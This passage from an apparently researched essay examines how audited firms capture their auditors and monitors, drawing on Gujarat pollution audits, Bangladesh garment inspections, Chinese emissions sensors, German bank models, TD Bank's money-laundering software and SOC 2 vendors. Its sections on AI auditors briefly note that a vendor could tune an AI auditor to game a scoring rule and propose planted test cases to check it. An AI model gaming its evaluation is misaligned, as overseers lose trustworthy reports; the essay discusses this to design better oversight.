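Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees but, at least until 2019, not the backchecks. The board's leaders approved all three in 2012, but the audits rested on a court order, so the changes also needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. That year J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that auditors' work would be double-checked. Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reading the reports themselves and nobody was repeating measurements on site. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

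Software now assigns auditors to plants. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, neither auditors nor officials have any discretion over the assignments. The plants still pay a fixed fee for the audit, and J-PAL does not mention a central pool for the fees. If the money goes straight from plant to auditor, a side payment is easier to arrange, even though the plant can no longer threaten to hire someone else. Random assignment was still in force in 2020, according to *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice of a board order from the compliance company Simpliance.

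The only later check on the audits is not encouraging, but it is hard to interpret. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, examined reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, records that the data in those reports did not match the board's inspections or, where plants had them, continuous emission sensors. The chapter does not specify whether the auditors' figures were too low, and readings from different days will differ anyway. Many of the units were power stations, refineries and other large plants, whereas those in the experiment were small and medium-sized.

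CAG's findings about the board are clearer. The board had not raised missing data with the auditors, although only six of the 26 reports estimated total pollution emitted, and five of those did so incorrectly. The state had meanwhile abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Backchecks need staff to visit plants and take samples, so they were probably the hardest part of the reform to keep.

Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but changed nothing. National rules came much later, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) required random assignment of registered auditors but left fees to later guidelines. The rules make a designated agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance without specifying how, and they also list audits that a firm commissions itself among an auditor's functions. The government chose that agency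 in March 2026, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May, the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### American grant auditors who lost clients

The Gujarat reforms combined independence from clients with better pay and closer monitoring. A study of American grant audits comes closer to isolating the effect of dependence on clients. A change in federal rules made some auditors more dependent on their remaining clients but left the requirements for auditing those clients unchanged.

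Universities, charities, local governments and other bodies that spend more than a set amount of federal money in a year must hire a private auditor to check their accounts and whether they followed the conditions of their grants. In 2015 the threshold rose from 500,000 to 750,000 dollars, which exempted about a tenth of recipients. Almost all the exempt organisations stopped having the audits, so auditors with small clients lost business through no fault of their own.

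Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu (2024), in *Contagious Deregulation*, compared those auditors with others who had no clients below the new threshold but at least one just above it, between 1 and 1.5 million dollars. They compared how the two groups' verdicts changed from 2013–2015 to 2016–2018, a method called difference-in-differences. This cancels out anything that affected all auditors equally, such as a better economy.

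Before the change, 7.2 percent of audits ended in a negative opinion. Afterwards, the rate among auditors exposed to the loss of clients fell by 3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop of about 41 percent. Adverse opinions, which auditors reserve for serious failures, fell by 84 percent, though they were already rare. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016. Hajda and colleagues found almost the same result when they compared the same auditor with the same client before and after the change.

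Auditors had reason to worry about issuing a negative opinion. Afterward, the client was about 17 percent more likely to drop out of the audited group, usually because it no longer received large federal grants. Clients that stayed were about 11 percent more likely to change auditors. Auditors who lost clients in these ways struggled to replace them, and the average auditor in the data had fewer than four clients.

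Nobody re-examined the grants in a backcheck, so fewer negative opinions could in principle mean that clients were behaving better. Hajda and colleagues concede that they can't fully separate this explanation from auditor leniency, but the evidence favours leniency. Negative opinions fell by about the same proportion among clients that had been above 750,000 dollars all along, for whom only their auditor's other business had changed. Auditors may also have cut prices to compete and then done less work, which could make their opinions more lenient even without fear of losing a client.

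Hajda and colleagues also modeled the auditor's decision to estimate how often auditors would give negative opinions if doing so no longer had a recurring downside for them, as might be roughly true of a government auditor who cannot lose clients. The predicted rate rose from 8.2 to 19.1 percent. This increase probably overstates the effect of fee dependence alone, because the downside in the model includes the effort of a thorough audit, which government auditors also have to make.

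### Applying the four changes to an AI auditor

The incentives in Gujarat influenced auditors who wanted to keep their clients and certificates, but with an AI auditor they would have to influence the company that sells and configures it. All four changes could in principle be adapted, but some would need much more than a new rule about who pays.

Random assignment would require a pool of approved auditors and a regulator or other outside body to draw from it. That body would also have to control the auditors' settings, such as the alert threshold. Pollution auditors were easy to swap because they all measured the same things in the same way. Connecting an AI auditor to a firm's records may take weeks, so firms would have to provide data in a common format or keep each assigned auditor for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for much the same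 reason. The auditors in the pool would need to run on different AI models, or assigning them at random may change very little.

Central payment is the simplest of these changes to copy. A regulator could charge every audited firm a levy and pay vendors a fixed fee. The fee would have to cover computing costs and human follow-up of doubtful cases, or vendors would save money by reading fewer records. The regulator would also have to bar vendors from selling other software to the firms they audit, because a firm could use a generous contract for a compliance product as a side payment.

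Backchecks matter most and are the easiest to get wrong. Running the same AI system again on the same records tests only whether it is consistent. In Gujarat, engineering colleges went back to the chimney and took new readings. A backcheck on an invoice auditor would similarly ask the supplier what it delivered or count the goods in the warehouse. That takes legal access, staff and a budget, which Gujarat never found for its own backchecks. Some verdicts, such as whether a privacy policy is adequate, can't be checked against a physical measurement, and a panel of independent experts may be the best check available for them.

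Software makes one kind of check easier. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator wouldn't release extra soot to test a pollution auditor, but it could insert hundreds of false invoices into a company's records. The planted cases would have to look like ordinary ones to the auditor, and the firm would have to be kept from knowing which they were.

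Paying for accuracy requires those checks to be in place first. It would also need a more careful formula than Gujarat's, which averaged the differences between audit and backcheck across pollutants, so overstating one pollutant could offset understating another. A vendor can tune a program to a scoring rule far more precisely than a pollution auditor can adjust his habits. The score should therefore count missed violations separately from false alarms, and the regulator should keep changing the cases used to calculate it.

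## Factory inspections in Bangladesh: an inspectorate the factories did not control

Private auditors had checked at least two of the garment factories in the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka before it collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people. They audited both under the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a corporate platform for checking working conditions at suppliers. The auditors identified no safety risk, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*.

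In the best-documented Rana Plaza audit, a customer chose the auditor, whereas the polluting plants in Gujarat had picked their own. The labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign reports in *Textile industry certificates more for show than safety* that a BSCI member appointed the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland to audit Phantom Apparel a few months before the collapse. This was a social audit, which covers such matters as child labour, working hours and fire exits, and the assignment did not include the strength of the building. The human rights lawyers at ECCHR acknowledge this in *More for show than safety*, but they accuse TÜV Rheinland of ignoring professional standards and overlooking child labour and forced overtime.

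The Canadian retailer Loblaw had bought similar audits from another company, Bureau Veritas. Victims' representatives sued in Canada, but the courts dismissed the claims. BTW Media reports that, according to the court record, Loblaw had not expressly asked for a structural assessment and social auditors were not structural engineers.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the factories influenced what their customers asked for, so the missing structural check was a gap in coverage rather than evidence of capture. Software using the same checklist would also have passed the building.

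Auditors also miss hazards they are supposed to check for. In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 workers at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan, where locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that both hazards violated.

### Who paid the auditor, and who had been there before

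Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked for patterns in what social auditors record. One of the world's largest auditing companies gave them records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company's health and safety items covered emergency preparedness, fire safety, toilets and the work floor, with no category for the building's structure. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations of all kinds per audit.

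The researchers compared different audits of the same factory. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations than when the buyer paid. They recorded 4 percent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Each additional in-house course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, while graduate degrees made no detectable difference. All-female and mixed teams recorded 6 to 7 percent more violations than all-male teams.

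The effect of payment looks small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One reason may be that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid probably couldn't replace a strict auditor. The study also measures something different, because nobody repeated the audits. Short and colleagues could see that some auditors were stricter than others, but not how many violations they all missed. Payment was also not assigned at random, although interviews with the auditing company suggested that buyers did not base the decision on a factory's record.

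Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors so that someone new sees the factory. For an AI auditor, rotation would require switching to a different system, since the same model may overlook the same things every year.

### How the Accord worked

In May 2013, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that set up a new inspectorate. The first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had joined, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the Accord's successor, the International Accord.

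Each brand paid for the inspectorate in proportion to how much clothing it sourced from Bangladesh, up to 500,000 dollars a year. But the brands shared control with unions through a steering committee, which had up to three seats for each and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. Factory owners had no seats on the committee, though suppliers could sit on an advisory board.

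The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The inspector chose the inspection staff. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. A brand could submit its own inspections if the inspector thought them good enough, but the inspector's staff still had to visit every factory at least once.

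Within two weeks of a visit, the inspector had to write a report and share it with the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands. The report and any repair plan had to be made public within six weeks. The inspector also publicly named factories that were slow to act.

Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory refused, its customers had to send a notice, then send a warning, and finally stop buying from it. A factory that refused therefore risked losing every customer that had signed.

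Binding arbitration was meant to stop brands from continuing to buy from cheap, dangerous factories. A union could bring a complaint against a brand to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's award.

Workers could also complain confidentially to the inspectorate about hazards an inspector might not see. They could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and they held at least half the seats on each factory's safety committee. Together with the Accord's union seats, these arrangements gave a large part of the enforcement to the people the safety rules protect. Job applicants have a similar stake in audits of the software that screens them, but they have no obvious union to fill such seats.

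### The companies' own scheme

A group of mostly American companies, including Gap, Walmart and Target, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Gap had already turned down a binding safety agreement in 2012, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. The Alliance also inspected factories and had similar goals, but its members accepted fewer binding commitments, including on paying for repairs. Its main threat, like the Accord's, was to suspend factories. According to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Alliance tracks progress in third annual report*, the Alliance planned to suspend any factory that had not finished its high-priority repairs by July 2018.

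When the Alliance closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of repairs. Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete* adds that 428 factories had finished all the material items in their original plans. The Accord's figure in late 2017 was 81 percent, according to a report summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*.

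These figures don't show which design was better. The Alliance's figure is from about a year later, the schemes covered different groups of factories, and the Accord's total included repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. Each scheme also reported on its own success. Still, the Alliance's rate suggests that the threat of lost orders can get many repairs done without union seats or arbitration.

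### Safety, wages and jobs

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used six national labour force surveys from 2003 to 2016 to estimate how workers fared after the collapse. They used synthetic control, comparing garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries whose pay and conditions had previously followed the same trends. An index of working conditions, covering benefits and health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages were about 20 percent higher than in the comparison group in late 2013 but 20 to 25 percent lower by 2016. Total employment in the industry did not noticeably fall, although the number of registered factories did.

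The wage result is worrying, but it doesn't show the effect of the inspections alone. Bossavie and colleagues estimate the combined effect of the inspections, the December 2013 rise in the garment industry's minimum wage, and buyers' growing wariness of factories that subcontracted. They suggest that factories may have recovered the cost of better conditions by paying women less.

A randomised trial of one cheaper measure found no such cost. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers and 84 of their suppliers in 2017 and 2018. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have joint safety committees of workers and managers, and the buyers began enforcing this requirement at a randomly chosen half of the factories. Enforcement raised compliance by 0.22 standard deviations and an index of physical safety and awareness by 0.16. At the 62 factories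 with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15 percent.

Boudreau detected no loss of wages or jobs. The safety gain was no longer statistically significant some months later, and badly managed factories did not improve. A committee costs far less than strengthening a building, so the trial can't show whether major repairs would reduce wages.

### Objections to the Accord

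Factory owners seem to have been largely right when they complained that foreign brands demanded safety and left them to pay for it. In BenarNews' *Safety reforms in Bangladesh garment sector risk 'losing momentum'*, one owner said that renovation cost 6 million taka per factory while the price of clothes had not risen. The Accord required brands to agree terms that made repairs financially feasible, or to help with loans or direct payments. But it set no minimum price, and Bossavie and colleagues report that factories financed most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed for lower prices.

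A second complaint was that a private inspectorate displaced the state. There was little to displace in 2013, because government inspectors lacked technical expertise, announced their visits in advance and had up to three years to return to a factory with violations. Still, a good private scheme may relieve a government of the pressure to build its own, and the Accord's supporters among labour groups agree that the state should eventually take over. The national inspectorate remains active, and in July 2026 it halted production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*).

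The schemes' dependence on buyers is a harder objection to answer. A buyer's threat to stop ordering means little to a factory that sells to other buyers, and NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the two schemes together covered only about 63 percent of workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories. Brands also held half the votes on the Accord's committee. In 2019 they argued against moving quickly on boiler inspections because they feared antagonising the factory owners.

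### After the handover

Some owners fought the Accord in court, and the Bangladeshi government threatened to shut it down. In 2019 the Accord's steering committee agreed to hand its work in Bangladesh to a local body, the Ready-Made Garments Sustainability Council (RSC). The RSC took over the Accord's staff, infrastructure and inspections on 1 June 2020, according to the International Accord's *RSC*. Its board has 18 members, six each from brands, unions and manufacturers' associations, so the unions' share of the votes fell from half to a third and the owners gained a third.

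Because the RSC inherited the staff, changes after 2020 are some evidence of the board's effect, though there is no comparison group and the handover came during the pandemic. Most of that evidence appears in *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo by Clean Clothes Campaign and two allies. They are a party to the dispute and want the owners off the board, but many of their figures come from the RSC's own records and from trade data.

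The board changed the rules so that a factory close to losing its customers could get extra time if it showed "willingness/cooperativeness" or had fixed 90 percent of its original hazards. The remaining 10 percent might include a missing fire alarm system. In 2021, the RSC moved 24 factories to the final stage, in which a factory loses all its Accord customers. It moved 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. Safer factories could also explain the decline, but minutes of a 2023 board meeting record that it had become "much easier" for factories to leave the warning process.

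Owners also gained control of part of the punishment. The first Accord agreements required brands to drop every factory that shared an owner with an expelled one. The owners' associations issue a customs permit that most exporters need, and in the 2019 deal they promised to withdraw an expelled factory's permit within four weeks. Brands had to drop all of the owner's factories only if the associations missed that deadline. Withdrawal took more than 13 months on average, but the RSC never imposed this penalty. At least 44 of the 57 factories that the RSC expelled were still exporting more than 60 days later, and 13 of them shipped to Accord brands.

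The labour groups blame the board for all this and describe the senior staff as competent. If they are right, the owners mostly influenced what happened after an inspection and had much less effect on what the inspectors wrote, though even an honest report does little for workers if the factory can ignore it.

The owners do not completely control the RSC. In November 2025, as the RSC prepared to take complaints about labour rights beyond safety, the main owners' association told its members not to respond to such complaints, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). The International Accord's *Statement* (2025) announced the expansion anyway.

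Boiler inspections fell behind and later partly caught up. The original Accord did not cover boilers, and in 2017 one exploded at the Multifabs factory, killing at least 11 workers. The RSC launched a boiler programme in December 2020, but four years later it had not completed inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. After pressure from unions and labour groups, the RSC agreed to hire 27 more engineers. By June 2026 it had inspected boilers at 1,302 of the 1,387 factories that had them, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026).

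By then, the RSC had verified repairs for 81 percent of 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards. It had verified repairs for 13 percent of boiler hazards, although factories reported that 73 percent were fixed or ready for checking. Regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025. For about 60 percent of the boiler hazards, the evidence of a repair is still the factory's own report.

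## Monitors that regulated firms run themselves: power plant sensors and bank software

Sensors and software can replace a firm's own reports with a continuous, automatic record. Regulators of pollution and banking were relying on such records well before large language models existed. But the regulated firm often buys, installs and configures the monitor, so automation may only change how the firm can influence the result.

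### Readings of the law inside software

Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, warned in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) that compliance software contains contestable readings of the law and hides them. Under American money-laundering law, for example, a bank must report transactions of 5,000 dollars or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. A program can't apply "reason to suspect" directly, so someone has to replace the phrase with a rule such as "two transfers that add up to 10,000 dollars within five days". That rule is a legal judgment that a lawyer could dispute, but in the software it looks like a technical setting, and the managers who read the program's reports may never see it.

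A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work, called the article essential reading after the financial crisis. Much of the public debate then assumed that a few new institutions and rule changes would fix financial regulation, and paid little attention to the private technology firms used to comply.

Bamberger's explanation of how software could mislead doesn't establish how often it does. Better evidence comes from cases where someone could compare a monitor's output with an independent measurement.

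### Sensors on Chinese power plants

A continuous emissions monitor on a power plant's chimney measures the concentration of a pollutant in the gas and records it automatically, usually every hour. It covers nights and weekends, which a visiting auditor can't. China's environment ministry began requiring some plants, mainly heavy polluters, to install these monitors in 2007. From the end of 2013, 14,410 firms had to upload their hourly readings to public websites.

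In July 2014, existing coal-fired power plants in China had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide. The limit fell from 400 to 50 milligrams per cubic metre in "key regions" (populous, badly polluted areas such as those around Beijing and Shanghai) and to 200 elsewhere. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' readings with satellite measurements from before and after the deadline. Plant managers can't tamper with a satellite, but it detects sulphur dioxide from every source in the area, so the comparison was limited to 35 fairly isolated plants, each with at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

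Outside the key regions, sensor readings fell by about 28 percent and satellite readings by about 19 percent (converted from the paper's logarithmic changes). The two declines were almost equal among plants with at least 70 percent of local capacity. In the key regions, where the new limit was much harder to meet, sensor readings fell by about 40 percent but satellite readings did not change.

Karplus and colleagues consider it plausible that some plants in the key regions falsified readings or left out bad ones. Penalties for false data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit. Plants there also reported much better compliance after gaps in their data. These gaps lasted 19 days on average, and the plants blamed them on faulty pollution controls. Nearby factories do not explain the result, because their sensors showed no significant change in emissions.

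Another explanation involves no false readings. Some plants had sensors on only some of their boilers, and they may have shifted production to dirtier boilers without sensors. Every published figure would then be accurate, but the plant's total emissions could stay the same.

The evidence for the key regions is fairly limited, with only 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants, and a margin of error that includes a real fall of almost a fifth. Misreporting was also far from universal. The plants' own sensors in the key regions showed hourly compliance dropping from 100 percent to around 50 percent once the new limit applied, and a plant that could freely invent its readings would hardly have reported so many violations.

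### Air-quality stations and who controlled them

Automation worked much better when the people being judged no longer handled the data. Chinese cities also have stations that measure pollution in the surrounding air, and the central government partly judges local officials by the results. Until the early 2010s, local environmental bureaus collected these readings and passed them on without outside validation. They could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number.

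The government then connected the stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He et al., 2019) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city joined. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump on those days, so the air had probably not become dirtier. The paper found statistically significant underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities for which it could estimate the change separately.

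The same instruments measured PM10 before and after the change, so better sensors can't explain the result. After the change, local officials could no longer edit the figures before anyone else saw them. At the power plants, by contrast, the company being checked still ran the sensors, decided which boilers had them and reported sensor faults.

However, local officials still had physical access to the air-quality stations. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. After a series of such scandals, China made tampering with air-quality monitors a crime, according to Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016). Cities could also improve the readings legally by cleaning up the air around the monitors. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a policy bulletin,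 reports that 72 cities had official documents describing measures near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression. These measures benefit people living close to a station, but they make its readings a worse guide to the air in the rest of the city.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. It paid the companies itself and barred them from operating in their home cities. It also split most provinces between two operators, which made neighbouring cities easier to compare. These safeguards resemble those in the Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors and paid them centrally, but a city could still buy other services from its operator.

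Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that many cities did so. Their sample includes only pairings of a city with one of the six companies that had at least one contract between 2015 and 2018. In 2015, before the reform, 12.5 percent of these pairings had a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, the chance of a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's own operator than for the other five companies. Once a city had signed a contract with its own operator, the pollution reported by its stations fell, but satellite readings did not. The increase in contracts occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Cities also took less enforcement action over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station.

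Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's improvement. Cities chose when to sign, so a city might have signed just as its pollution was about to change for other reasons, but such a change should have appeared in the satellite data too. The study is probably the best direct evidence that a customer can capture the operator of an automated monitor without paying for the monitoring.

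### Banks that calculate their own requirements

Bank regulators went further and let banks design the measuring instrument. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. The first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, set that part at 8 percent for an ordinary company loan, whether the borrower was sound or close to failure. This encouraged risky lending, because a risky loan earned more interest than a safe one and needed no more capital.

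The Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models if a supervisor approved them. The calculation has three steps:

1. The bank's model estimates the borrower's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to repay within the next year.
2. A formula set by regulators converts this probability into a risk weight.
3. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight and then by 8 percent to get the required capital.

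A typical company in the German data had an estimated default probability of 0.38 percent. Without collateral, that gives a risk weight of 65 percent, so a loan of 100 euros requires 5.19 euros of capital. If the estimate were 0.54 percent, the loan would require 6.09 euros. The capital requirement rises fastest at low default probabilities, so reducing an estimate by a given amount saves the most capital for the safest borrowers.

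*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks took advantage of this. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models for one portfolio of loans at a time, so for several years each of the 45 had some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates did not. The researchers looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one with an approved model for its loan and one still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the same company's chance of defaulting within a year.

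For the same company in the same year, estimated default probabilities were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's capital. Between 2008 and 2012, loans under approved models defaulted slightly more often than the others, even though banks had estimated a lower average default probability for them (1.8 percent against 2.6 percent). Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk, though the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample.

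Banks underestimated default rates most where doing so reduced their required capital most. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, but 0.53 percent did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital by 34.7 billion euros, or 76 percent of the existing requirement for the unsecured part of these loans.

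A recession does not seem to explain why the approved estimates understated defaults. The data begin in 2008, but the same banks' estimates for loans whose models were still awaiting approval did not understate defaults, and those borrowers went through the same recession. Supervisors also tended to approve the best models first, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. If staff had simply edited the numbers, estimates would have fallen when existing loans moved to an approved model, but they did not. The bias was worse in loans made after the reform than in loans made just before it. This may be because staff became less keen to record bad impressions in the models' subjective inputs, such as the quality of a company's management. A supervisor could approve the model's equations and still get a biased result, because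 the bank kept control of the inputs.

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking standards, agreed on an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets multiplied by their risk weights) with the standard weights, and it can't use a total below 72.5 percent of that figure. If the standard method gives 100 billion euros, the bank has to count at least 72.5 billion.

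The floor limits the damage without requiring a supervisor to prove that any estimate is wrong, but it may leave a good deal of bias in place. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49 percent for loans under approved models and 61.6 percent for loans under the standard method. The lower figure is about 80 percent of the higher one, so a gap of that size would not trigger the floor. This comparison is rough because the two sets of loans are not identical and the floor applies to a bank's total. A higher floor would limit more bias but also remove more of the reward for lending to borrowers who really are safe.

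### What TD Bank left out

Banks also use software to look for money laundering in their customers' payments. The software raises an alert when a customer's activity meets the conditions of a rule, called a scenario, such as cash deposits above a set total within a week. An employee investigates the alert and, if the activity looks suspicious, the bank reports it to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. This is automated compliance rather than an audit, but the authorities depend on the resulting reports.

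In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the laws against money laundering. Its software left 92 percent of transaction volume, about 18.3 trillion dollars, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The bank added no new detection scenarios to the software between 2014 and 2022. Three money-laundering networks moved more than 670 million dollars through its accounts, one of them with help from five employees.

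FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how this happened in much more detail. TD Bank admitted the facts in its guilty pleas but neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order.

The largest gap was in which transactions the software monitored. It left out domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries most American wages and bill payments, and it covered few cheques. In 2012, employees proposed a scenario to monitor the domestic transfers, but a senior manager rejected it. From 2018, the bank's internal reviews recorded Automated Clearing House transfers as covered, though nobody had tested which transactions the software read. It monitored only the small share that were international.

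The software monitored some payments but used alert thresholds they would rarely reach. In 2017 TD Bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone. It later added Zelle payments to scenarios designed for wire transfers, one of which raised an alert when a personal account received at least 10,000 dollars within five business days. Zelle customers could send no more than 2,500 dollars a day and 10,000 dollars in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days. The bank repeatedly cited these scenarios to at least one regulator as evidence that it monitored Zelle, without disclosing the thresholds.

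Other failures came from the data fed into the software. In June 2023, about 7 percent of outgoing international wires were wrongly recorded as going to the United States, so scenarios for high-risk countries could miss them. Staff thought the error might have existed for ten years.

FinCEN traces most of this to cost. Every alert takes an employee's time, and in 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. Its two most senior anti-money-laundering officers listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove countries but not add them. In 2011 managers "paused" a monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, and it stayed off for at least a decade.

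Much of the money in the unmonitored 92 percent must have been ordinary wages and bills, so the figure doesn't show what share of the crime the bank missed. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report at about 1.5 billion dollars, less than a hundredth of one percent of the unmonitored total. But investigators could count only what they later found, and nobody knows how much else the software would have flagged.

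The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, and FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion. The OCC (2024), which regulates national banks, imposed another $450 million.

### Capture through configuration

A firm that can set a monitor's scope, thresholds or inputs can hide violations without falsifying its output. Backchecks like those in Gujarat would not have found TD Bank's main failure, which lay in payments that never produced an alert. A second investigator could have agreed with every decision on the alerts and still missed those payments. Likewise, a second sensor on a power plant's monitored boiler would confirm the first sensor's readings but would not cover the boiler next to it.

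To find gaps of this kind, a checker needs information from outside the monitor's settings, such as the satellite data used in China or the actual defaults used in Germany. A fairly simple test of scope is to compare the total value of payments a bank processes with the total its software monitors. TD Bank did roughly this in 2023, when it compared its old software with a replacement. One presentation to executives showed that the new system would cover an extra 220 billion dollars of transactions a month, an increase of 123 percent. The executives did not tell the regulators, so the test also needs to be run by someone with a reason to act on the result.

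Thresholds are harder to judge because any threshold leaves something out. A bank that investigated every payment would overwhelm its staff with false alarms and probably miss more crime. Checkers can sample cases just below a threshold to see how many deserved an alert. They can also review past changes to the settings. Honest tuning should sometimes increase the number of alerts, as new products and new kinds of crime appear. If nearly every change reduces them, and the firm has no evidence that its risks have fallen, it is probably choosing the settings for its own convenience. At TD Bank, the rule for updating the country list made this explicit. Capture does not require intent, so this would count even if the managers wanted only to save money.

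Changes to an AI auditor would be harder to trace than changes to a numeric threshold. A written instruction to ignore "immaterial" discrepancies may have the same effect as a higher threshold, but it gives the regulator no number to compare with last year's. The regulator would have to run the old and new instructions on the same records and check which violations the auditor no longer flags.

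## AI compliance platforms and security reports: the Delve allegations of 2026

TD Bank ran its own monitoring software, but many young technology companies buy compliance software from a vendor that also introduces them to an auditor. Delve, a San Francisco startup, sold such a product and advertised AI agents that collect and verify evidence. In March 2026, a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused the company in *Delve* (2026) of writing its customers' audit reports, including the auditors' conclusions, and of relying on audit firms that signed without checking. Delve denies this. In May, Fortune still described the claims as allegations in *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026).

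### What a SOC 2 report attests

Most of the disputed documents are SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports. SOC reports date from 2011 and follow standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. They concern companies that handle other organisations' data, such as cloud hosts and payroll processors. The company hires a certified public accountant (CPA) to examine its controls, meaning safeguards such as access reviews, staff training and breach response plans. The CPA then gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed and whether they work. For the more demanding version, called Type II, the CPA must test the controls over an observation period, typically three months for Delve's customers.

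No law requires a SOC 2 report, but business customers often insist on one in their contracts. In Corporate Compliance Insights, the chief executive of Coverbase, another vendor, described purchasing teams that demand the report and move on once they have it.

The report is worth something to these buyers because a CPA must be independent of the client, must follow the AICPA's standards and answers to a state licensing board. Most software vendors are not CPA firms, so they can't give the opinion themselves. Many promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours, but SOC 2 examinations never use that word, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The CPA gives an opinion on a particular set of controls, and those controls may be poor.

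### How vendors and auditors depend on each other

Dozens of vendors now sell SOC 2 software, and they dominate online search results, so a company that needs a report often finds a vendor before it finds an accountant. Some vendors refer customers to a network of accounting firms, many of them small and some with overseas operations.

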